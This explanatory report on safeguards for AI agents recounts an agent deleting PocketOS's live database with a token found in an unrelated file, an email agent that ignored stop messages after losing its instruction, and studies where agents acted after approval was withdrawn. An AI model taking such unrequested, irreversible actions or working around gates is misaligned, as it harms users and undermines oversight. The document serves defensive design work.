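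Some actions lose their value if delayed. A customer in a live chat needs an answer now, and a warning about a burst pipe is useless two days later. An email can usually wait a few minutes, which is long enough to catch a wrong address if someone checks, but probably not long enough to discover that its contents are false. A message has no reversible part to send first, but designers can sometimes split other urgent actions into a quick reversible part and a slow irreversible one. For example, an agent that detects a stolen password could lock the account immediately and delay any deletion of its files.

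## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. Railway, which hosted the database, already had a 48-hour delay on deletions, but it covered only those that people made through Railway's website. The agent sent its command to Railway's programming interface, or API, which deleted data immediately.

### What the agent did

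PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the database deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The agent then used a single API call to delete the volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds,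 according to Crane.

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, though reports disagree about the date. In his post about the incident, Crane places it on a Friday afternoon and calls April 23 "the day before our incident". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, dates Crane's post to Saturday, April 25, but also calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

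On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This explanation fits the facts, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong because agents' reports on their own work are often unreliable. The agent also wrote that it had broken a standing rule against destructive commands. Read literally, the rule it quoted covers only git, a program for tracking versions of code, and not the deletion of a disk at a hosting company. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model cannot be the only layer of safety.

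### A delay on one route

*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, describes the delay on the company's website. The system checked that the user was an administrator and, if the account had two-factor authentication, asked for a second proof of identity. It then scheduled the deletion, emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours for anyone to cancel. If the process failed, the system cleared the scheduled deletion and reported the error.

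However, the code in that post delays a deletion only if the request asks for a delay and includes both the user's identity and a record of the change. If any of these is missing, it deletes the volume immediately. A fail-safe version would hold such requests instead. Whether or not the API used the same code, it also deleted volumes immediately when the caller did not ask for a delay.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the API worked this way because companies use it in automated scripts, which rely on commands with a valid token running without further confirmation. The agent's request was authenticated, so the API handled it like a request from any other script.

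Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described deletion through the API as permanent, and at least one other customer had already lost data this way. In *Postgres volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported using the same API command on April 13 to remove one of two conflicting volumes and choosing the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. That reply probably came before the PocketOS incident, though the forum page gives only an approximate date.

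### The recovery and the repairs

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Both men say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 message confirming the recovery.

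Crane believed the volume's backups were gone because Railway stored them in the volume itself. Abdelwahab says that the command only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. So the deletion could still be reversed, but Crane had no way of knowing that. Customers can't plan around a backup they don't know about, which makes it a poor safeguard. The customer who lost a volume on April 13 was told only that the deletion was permanent.

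Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on volume deletions to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the change on May 1. The new delay would very likely have saved PocketOS's data, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes. It also suits automated scripts better than a confirmation prompt, because a script can send its command and carry on.

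Railway published these descriptions of its own product while under heavy criticism, but posts by its customers offer a partial check. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, posted in August, alfer-svg (2026) complained that a volume was still there after attempts to delete it through the API, the website and the command line had all appeared to succeed. Railway's automated support replied that the volume was in a 48-hour hold that nobody could shorten. By then, the delay seems to have applied to the volume itself, whichever route the command took.

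Abdelwahab's claim that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours" is too broad, though. On May 7 a customer accidentally replaced a volume that held live data. Railway support replied that it could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours, but not one that the customer had wiped (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). Railway's *Backups* still states that wiping a volume deletes all backups. The table shows several ways to lose a database on Railway after the changes.

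| Route to losing the data | Safeguard after the changes |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the volume on the website | 48-hour hold |
| Delete the volume through the API | 48-hour hold |
| Wipe the volume | None, according to the May support reply |
| Delete its files with Railway's command-line program | The program refuses to do this for an AI agent |
| Delete the records using the database's own password | Outside the hold, because the volume stays in place |

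One program enforces the refusal in the fourth row, which Railway describes in its command-line documentation. Users can also log in to a running Railway service, where an ordinary delete command could presumably remove the same files.

The hold can also inconvenience customers. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer on the free plan who could not reinstall a program because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. Support replied that customers had no way to force the deletion. This is a minor problem compared with losing a production database.

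### What the token could do

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab adds that Railway would revisit this.

Both have a point. Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token that a customer can create: one for the whole account, one for a single workspace, and one for a single environment of one project. All three limit where a token works rather than which commands it can send. (Outside apps can also get access through a separate login system, with permissions that the user approves.) A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the agent. But PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest token might have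 reached the live volume. A token that could only change domains would have been safer, and a separate credential for each action would have been safer still.

PocketOS also made mistakes. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway.

### An instruction the agent lost

In February 2026 another agent, OpenClaw, which runs on a user's own computer, deleted a large part of the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and the only gate was her added instruction, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox (Yue's account, quoted in Willison 2026).

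Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents replace the earlier text with a summary when a long session reaches that limit, a process called compaction. Yue says her instruction was lost during compaction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents this as her belief, which is safer because the published screenshots show what the agent did but not what its summary left out.

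Yue messaged the agent from her phone, telling it to stop, but it kept going. She had to run to the computer and end the programs herself, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The screenshots show the agent planning to move messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

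The request for approval and the messages telling the agent to stop both depended on the agent reading text and acting on it. The test inbox could not reveal this flaw because it was too small to trigger compaction. The agent only needed to read the emails to suggest deletions, so a better gate was a credential that did not allow it to delete any. Had Yue given it one, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

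### Checking every route

Besides the two-key principle, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Checking one route to an object is of little use if another route is left unchecked.

Railway's API checked authority, in that it verified the token, but it lacked the other condition, the 48-hour wait. So for agents, the principle has to cover every condition of a gate. If a deletion on the website requires an administrator, a second proof of identity and a delay, a deletion through the API needs equivalent protection. The conditions need not be identical, since a script cannot answer a prompt on a phone, but neither route should be easier for an agent to misuse.

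Such a gate is most reliable when it is built into the resource itself. If each program that can delete a volume has its own check, a developer may forget to add one to a new program, and old programs may never have had one. Cooper described the command the agent used as a "legacy endpoint", meaning an old part of the API that Railway had not updated. If the storage service instead holds every deletion, the hold applies whichever command the agent uses.

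The resource must also check what each credential is for. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Railway's breach of October 2026, an internal system accepted a credential meant only for building customers' software. Limits on people may also not apply to tokens. Railway now lets a company restrict which projects its staff can reach, but according to Railway's *Access groups*, this does not change what a workspace token can reach.

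Even a gate on the resource covers only the actions its designer thought of. Wiping the disk, deleting every record or destroying the encryption key has much the same effect as deleting the volume. Designers therefore need to start from the harm they want to prevent, here the loss of data, and list every way of causing it, which is difficult for a large system. An off-site backup that the agent cannot reach is valuable partly because it protects against methods the designers miss.

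### Separating the agent from the action

*Insuring Every Action* and *Governing Actions, Not Agents* describe one way to keep an agent away from these routes. The agent only proposes actions, and a separate program, called an executor, decides by fixed rules whether they go ahead.

Suppose PocketOS had used an executor and told it that the task was limited to the staging environment. When the agent proposed deleting a volume by its ID, the executor would have looked up the ID in Railway's records, found that the live service used the volume, and refused, regardless of what the agent believed about the volume.

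The agent might then have searched the developer's files for a token, as it did in April. Preventing that requires a workspace without stray credentials, and ideally a network connection that lets the agent reach the executor but not Railway's API. For a developer who runs an agent on a laptop, that is a much bigger change than installing a new tool.

Railway's own alternative, a server through which agents can manage projects using a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, has the same limit. Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" there, which may be roughly true of an agent with no other access to Railway. Railway was already promoting the server the day before the PocketOS deletion, but an agent that finds a token in a file can bypass it.

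Particle accelerators have long separated control from protection. Operators adjust the beam through control software, while a separate machine-protection system shuts the beam off if its own sensors detect a condition that could damage the equipment. A laboratory that lets an AI agent adjust the beam can leave the protection system able to shut it off and give the agent no way to change that system's limits. The agent's worst mistakes should then lead to lost beam time rather than damaged magnets. Replacing the protection system with an AI model's judgement would remove protection that engineers have already tested.

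But a machine-protection system does not assess whether an experiment is worth doing. It would let an agent collect useless measurements for a week as long as the beam stayed within its limits. An executor has the same weakness. If the volume in April really had belonged only to the staging environment, the rule would have allowed the deletion, even though deleting a disk is a strange way to fix a credential mismatch. In Yue's case, a rule could have stopped the agent from deleting emails, but it could not have identified which emails were worth keeping. Fixed rules work best where a company can say in advance what must never happen. The remaining decisions need a person or another model to judge them, or a way to undo them.

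### An agent looks for another way

When a fuze's conditions aren't met, the shell lands as a dud. The fuze does not look for another way to arm.

An agent with a task to finish may look for a way around a gate. At PocketOS, the credential mismatch acted as a kind of gate, though nobody had designed it as one. It stopped the agent, which then looked for a way to remove the obstacle, and then for a token that would let it do so. The agent did not have to want to cause harm to act this way. Abdelwahab's explanation is that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift.

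An agent may therefore respond to a refusal by trying another method, so the refusal's wording matters. In the August case, Railway's tools reported success while the volume was still visible, and the customer kept trying other methods. An agent that received the same messages might go on to wipe the volume, and the hold doesn't cover wiping. It would have less reason to continue if it were told that the volume was due for deletion on August 18 and that no further action was needed. A refusal could also name an acceptable next step, such as asking the user.

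The difference also affects how engineers should test a gate. Fuze engineers can test a device by dropping, heating and shaking it because they know roughly what an accident can do to it. To test a gate for agents, a company would need to give an agent a task that the gate blocks, leave a stray credential or an unguarded command within reach, and see what the agent does.

Such tests also go out of date, unlike fuze tests. A dropped shell hits the ground as hard in 2026 as it did in 1957, but newer models are better at finding their way around a computer system, so a gate that stopped last year's agent may not stop this year's. Better models also still make the original mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part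 of the data.

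## Two-step commands in power grids and agent software

The PocketOS agent destroyed a database with a single command. In a power grid, a control centre can open or close a circuit breaker with two commands, one to arm the breaker and one to move it. This practice is called select-before-operate. Its purpose is to check that the equipment received the command that the control centre meant to send. It doesn't give anyone time to reconsider, because the two commands may arrive only seconds apart.

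### Select, then operate

Electricity and water companies often send these commands using DNP3, a set of rules for exchanging data and instructions between computers. DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005) describes how a master computer in the control centre sends commands, such as tripping a breaker or closing a valve, to a computer in the substation, called an outstation, which carries them out.

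Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations* describes the steps. The master sends a select message containing everything needed for the operation, including which breaker to move and how. The outstation sends back a copy, which the master compares with the original. If they match, the master sends an operate message with the same contents. The outstation moves the breaker only if this message matches the select message. Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* describes the first step as telling the outstation to "select (or arm)" the output, and "arm" is also the term munitions engineers use.

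The select message also starts a timer, and the outstation rejects an operate message that arrives after the timer runs out. One protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it detects a fault, allows 10 seconds, according to its *DNP ETHERNET PROTOCOL SETTINGS*.

IEC 61850, an international standard for substation equipment, has a similar pair of commands. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* explains that once one computer has selected a device, the device rejects commands from any other computer. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model* says the standard's one-step command cannot prevent conflicts between computers commanding the same device.

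### Errors that two steps catch

Suppose an operator wants to open breaker 12. If a transmission error changes 12 to 21 in the select message, the outstation returns a copy with 21 in it, and the master stops. If the error is in the operate message instead, that message no longer matches the select, and the outstation rejects it. DNP3 messages also carry error-checking codes that catch most of these errors, so the two steps mainly guard against the ones the codes miss. If the operate message is delayed in a queue for a minute, the outstation rejects it because the timer has run out.

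Two-step commands help less when an operator picks breaker 21 by mistake, because the outstation correctly repeats 21 and the master finds nothing wrong. The operator may notice the mistake if the screen shows the selected breaker and waits for a second click. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) describes control software that can send the select and operate commands separately, which gives the operator time to check.

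The extra step slows other work. An outstation can handle only one select-and-operate pair at a time, and AVEVA's software stops requesting readings from it while a pair is pending. Software Toolbox's program uses one-step commands by default because they need fewer messages.

Some products also leave out part of the check. According to the manual for a FieldServer device, its driver treats outputs as permanently selected if it cannot mark them one by one, and does not check the returned copy, although the DNP3 specification requires that check.

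Neither step proves who sent it, so anyone who can send commands to the outstation can send a select, wait for the reply and send a matching operate. IEC 61850 calls one version "control with enhanced security", but NettedAutomation's *What is "Control with Enhanced Security"?* (2015) warns that the name has nothing to do with cyber security. This version adds a message reporting how the operation ended. A utility that wants to keep intruders out must authenticate commands separately.

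An AI agent with a valid credential can also complete both steps, much as it can type a confirmation phrase. Repeating the request back to the PocketOS agent would not have helped either, because the agent had sent the ID it meant to send. A more useful reply would add facts, for example that the disk holds a live database.

The most useful part of the grid design for agents is that the outstation both checks the command and carries it out. The outstation stores the selection, compares the operate message with it and then moves the breaker. In agent software, a person often approves an action in one system, and another system carries it out later.

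### When an approval goes out of date

Suppose an agent prepares a new version of a company's billing program, and a manager approves its release at 2:00. The agent reads the approval at 2:05 and runs some final tests. At 2:10 the manager learns that the new version charges some customers twice and withdraws the approval. At 2:12 the agent sends the release command. The deployment service confirms that the program file, the server and the settings have not changed, so it installs the faulty version and reports success.

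Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program relies on a fact that has changed since the program checked it. If the agent checked again just before sending the command, the gap would shrink from seven minutes to perhaps a second, but the manager could still withdraw the approval in that second. To close the gap, the service must check the approval and install the program in one operation that no other change can interrupt.

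*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a similar deployment and then looks for the same kind of error in real products. It lists 17 faults, all since fixed, in which Cursor, OpenClaw or Claude Code did something that an approval or standing permission did not cover. In five cases, something changed after the approval. For example, a user's approval to run a script still applied after the script's contents had changed. The other twelve faults could occur without any such change. In one, permission to run a command in one folder also worked in another. In another, a user who approved a plug-in at a fixed version could receive a different version.

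Each fix added a check for what had gone wrong, such as comparing the script with the approved copy. Thirteen of the 17 faults were in OpenClaw. The paper does not estimate how common such faults are.

### How agents respond to a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, with instructions that allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test program withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task through an unauthorized action.

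| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's service refused some of its requests under a cyber-security rule.

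The first column partly reflects the design of the test. In 22 of the 36 runs planned for each model, the agent had no way to learn of the change. But GPT-5.6 Sol also went ahead in 8 of the 14 runs where its ordinary tools could have revealed the change. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can hold a tool call until a person approves it and then run it without rechecking the facts. In 23 runs where the facts changed during the hold, it still made all 28 pending changes. A more careful model would not have helped, because the model had already made its request and had no chance to react.

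Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem too. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark. The official scorer gave full marks to changes that agents made after losing permission, because it checked only the final state of the database.

### A permission that works once

Santos-Grueiro's repair makes the service that carries out the action responsible for the check. When the service acts, it must have an approval that is still in force and covers exactly that action. The facts behind the approval must still be true, any required earlier steps must be complete, and the task must not have been cancelled.

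All this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose one manager approves a change to version 7 of a customer's record, and an edit then creates version 8. A second manager approves the change for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A service that checks each item separately would find the first manager's approval still in force and the second manager's evidence matching version 8, so it would make the change even though no current approval covers that version. The repair prevents this by labelling each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to.

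If one service holds both the approval and the data, it can lock them while it checks and acts. If separate services hold them, the approval service issues a reservation that permits one exact action, expires after a set time and can be used only once. The service that holds the data marks the reservation as used in the same operation that makes the change. In the billing example, the manager withdrew the approval at 2:10, so the approval service would not issue a reservation and the release at 2:12 would fail.

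A small gap remains, because a reservation stays valid until it expires even if the manager withdraws the approval behind it. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the gap is at most

τ + 2ε

With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. Computer-checked proofs confirm that the scheme works as long as approval records are accurate, the rules list every fact that matters, and no action bypasses the service.

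Santos-Grueiro also tested the repair with OpenHands, a coding agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet. The test program withdrew approval to publish code to the live system and did not tell the agent. A service that checked only the state of the code published it in all 12 runs, whereas one with the repair never did. In 11 of the 12 runs with the repair, the agent then followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a test system that it had separate permission to use. Giving an agent an approved alternative may therefore make it less likely to look for a way around a refusal.

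### Making the approval part of the workflow

Before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the credential to merge it. With an agent, the approver and the credential holder may be different. A log entry of "Alice approved" doesn't record which version of the code she saw or which company rules applied.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, make the approval part of the workflow's own transaction. An executor, which they call an adapter, holds the credential for the final action. The approver's decision and the evidence behind it go into a record that programs can add to but not alter. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

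- The steps actually taken included the required kind of approval.
- The approver decided under the version of the rules, and the earlier records, that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
- The item is identical to the one approved. If the approver edited it, only the edited version may go out.
- If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule, that use was valid.

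The researchers tested the design's checker on 999 generated workflow plans to see whether it could detect an approval step that was missing, was of the wrong kind, or covered only some routes. It made no errors. They then reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the approved item was available, its digital fingerprint matched. This shows that the method can preserve what someone approved, but not that it would stop an agent in live use.

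In the past decisions, reusing an approval when an identical request came up again would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews for code changes, but 17% for translations and 72% for writing suggestions. The reused decision would have differed from the recorded one in about 32% of those cases for translations and 38% for writing suggestions. Requiring a fresh approval each time would therefore add little work for code, and for text it would often produce a different decision.

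The researchers did not compare the design with an approval system in live use, and it allows only one approver per gate. It also requires that the agent have no other credential for the action, but the researchers note that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials. None of the four conditions covers a manager who withdraws an approval after recording it, so the billing release could still go wrong. A valid record also doesn't show that the approver made a good decision.

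### Pausing one action while another runs

Even an exact, up-to-date approval for one tool call can fail to stop other calls. Agents often make several calls at once to save time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether the others wait when one pauses for approval.

Khan examined six frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first five can pause for approval before an action, but in each of them an action running in parallel went ahead during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run. The tests used small fixed programs without an AI model, so a model's choices could not have affected the results.

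Khan describes this as a mismatch, possibly deliberate in some cases, between what users expect and what the frameworks do. Running branches in parallel saves time, and the frameworks don't formally guarantee that a pause in one branch stops the others. But a person who clicks "reject" probably assumes that nothing has happened yet.

In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for a later step did. A developer can therefore avoid the problem, at least on LangGraph, by giving the approval its own step.

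Khan also ran four live models on LangGraph, and the action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate is weak evidence about everyday use, because Khan chose three tasks that tended to produce parallel calls and set up the workflow so that the risky action ran beside the approval. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the two models tested mostly made changes one at a time. But when a task called for two risky actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models than GPT-4o may behave differently. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related faults, but none described a parallel action running while someone was deciding.

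The fix, called SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before it happens. It holds any action marked as needing approval until someone approves or rejects it, and keeps a rejected action blocked if the agent tries it again. It also blocks actions from cancelled runs. Harmless work, such as reading files, can continue. When Khan passed the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none went ahead during the pause.

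SoundGate also does not release the same action twice. LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning, so without this check, a payment made earlier in that step could be sent twice.

SoundGate holds an action only if somebody has marked it as needing approval. Suppose an agent tries to release the billing program and email customers about it at the same time, and only the release is marked. The email would go out while the manager was still deciding. To prevent that, the developer must either mark the email too or record that it depends on the release. Santos-Grueiro's scheme can check such dependencies, but someone still has to list them.

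### What a sound approval requires

These grid commands and software repairs support five properties, which the table applies to the billing release.

| Property | Billing example | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approval names the exact action | It covers one file, server and group of settings | Even a harmless edit needs a new approval |
| It expires | It lapses if the agent does not release the program in time | A slow but legitimate release needs another approval |
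| It works once | A repeated command cannot release the program again | The service must remember which approvals it has used |
| The service rechecks it at the moment of commitment | The deployment service confirms the approval as it installs the program | Releases stop if the approval service is down |
| It holds back everything that depends on it | The email to customers waits | Work takes longer, and someone must list the dependencies |

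The checks are fast. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking an approval, issuing a reservation and using it took about 50 milliseconds in total. SoundGate typically added about one millisecond to each change. Neither delay matters much if a person has already spent a minute reading the request.

Refusing legitimate actions is a larger drawback. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost none could use a reservation within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program, over 95% could, and almost all succeeded with a limit of 300 milliseconds. A company should therefore measure its own delays before setting a limit. It can also set two limits, such as an hour for the manager's approval and a second for a reservation issued just before the release.

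Approving only an exact action can also cause refusals. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version that the other approvals did not cover. In one LangChain test, all five models sent two approved changes to the same ticket together, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second. A company can reduce such refusals by tying the approval only to facts that affect the decision, but leaving out a relevant fact may allow a wrong action.

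One-time approvals make it harder to recover from a lost reply. If the connection fails during a release, the agent may have no confirmation of whether the program was installed. Bindschaedler and colleagues' adapter retries with the same identifier so the outside service can detect a repeat, but this works only if the service supports it. A held action can also wait indefinitely if the approver is away. Khan tested a timer that rejects the action after a set period, which is fail-safe but may stop useful work.

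Changing existing systems probably takes the most work. Khan's connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but a company must find every tool that can cause harm and route it through the gate. To recheck approval at the exact moment of commitment, the company must also change the service that acts, which it usually cannot do if a supplier runs it. It can put an executor in front of the supplier's service, but that leaves a short gap between the executor's check and the supplier's action unless the supplier accepts one-time permissions.

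## An experiment with 113 people approving an agent's actions

Software can ensure that an approval covers one exact action, is still in force and works only once, but not that the person who gave it judged the action well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people judge an agent's requests and whether setting rules in advance helps. People who set rules stopped less overreach than people who decided on every action as it came up, mainly because most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they then said yes.

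### One simulated day, three ways to supervise it

The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes on the study, supervising an assistant through a scripted day of handling email, getting to the airport and tidying up travel plans. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions without being asked.

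One group allowed or denied all 18 actions. Another had help from an AI model, which let eight actions go ahead and referred ten to the participant. The model could not deny any action, and it referred all seven overreach actions, so this group also decided on all seven. Before the day began, participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

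| Measure | Approving each action | Model review | Advance rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | High, but at most 97.1% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The ceiling of 97.1% follows from the "never" rules, which blocked 11 of that group's 385 required actions.

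After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules saved an average of 13 seconds compared with approving each action, but the data are also consistent with the rules taking 21 seconds longer.

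Late in the study, Yan recruited extra people for the rules group only, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 participants who joined earlier, the gaps were wider (25.0 and 19.0 points), but only 16 of those people had set rules.

### Rules that left the decision open

The 35 people in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules triggered prompts for the other 199. Participants approved 133 of those, so most of the 148 overreach actions that ran had a person's approval.

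The group without rules, which saw every action, approved only 40% of the overreach. If the rules group had approved its prompts at that rate, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the group without rules. The rules group therefore blocked less entirely because it approved a larger share of the overreach it was shown. The table shows how often each group approved each overreach action when prompted.

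| Overreach action | Approving each action | Model review | Advance rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
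| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Approving the call to the airport was hardly a mistake, since a user can reasonably accept an offer they didn't ask for. But the pattern remains when the call is excluded, with rates of 32%, 40% and 61%. Destroying the timesheet is the case closest to deleting "customers-v1", and over a third of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant do it.

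Some approvals also contradicted what participants had said minutes earlier, when Yan asked them about similar actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group was prompted to approve an action because their rule was "ask", although they had earlier answered "never" to a similar one. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Yan's data don't show why the rules group approved so much. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, leaving the prompts to more lenient people. This can't be the full explanation, because the group approved 133 of 245 actions (54%) even if we count every action that didn't reach a prompt as a refusal. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since people with rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for people asked to approve every action and twelve for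 people with model review. One guess is that setting rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the danger. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor measure of protection.

Both actions that read private information were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked any required action. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%. They didn't know which actions were coming, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open. The other categories were harder to decide, because a ban on spending would have stopped the required airport ride along with the lounge pass. Rules based on an amount or a recipient would ease that conflict.

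A working product would also have to recognise which tools spend, send or delete. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into these categories based on their descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered. The experiment used fixed categories, so these errors did not affect its results, but they would weaken advance rules in practice.

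### A short day with nothing at stake

The bank account and timesheet were fictional, and participants might guard their own more carefully. The three groups also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how many prompts they saw and which ones. The experiment therefore compares whole designs and does not establish that writing rules makes people approve more.

The study probably overstates how well human approval works in practice. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. A programmer may see hundreds of prompts in a day, nearly all for harmless commands.

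### Approval in real use

Anthropic put the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The August post announced that a model would replace manual approval as the default on most plans, so the company had a reason to present manual approval unfavourably.

A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 720 would have needed a person's permission, and a reviewing model refused seven of those. If the model was right each time, a person who approved all 720 without reading them would have been wrong seven times and would have had almost no feedback that reading matters.

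Planting a bad request gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

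The testers were not protecting their own code, which may have made them less careful. Each tester got only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, 17% is a very low refusal rate for people who had barely started.

The people in Yan's study who saw every action refused 60% of the overreach, more than four times the testers' rate. They were reading plain sentences such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", supervising was their only job, and over a third of the requests deserved a refusal. The testers were reading commands while coding, and only one of their prompts was planted. The two studies don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap, but everyday use of coding agents is much closer to the testers' situation.

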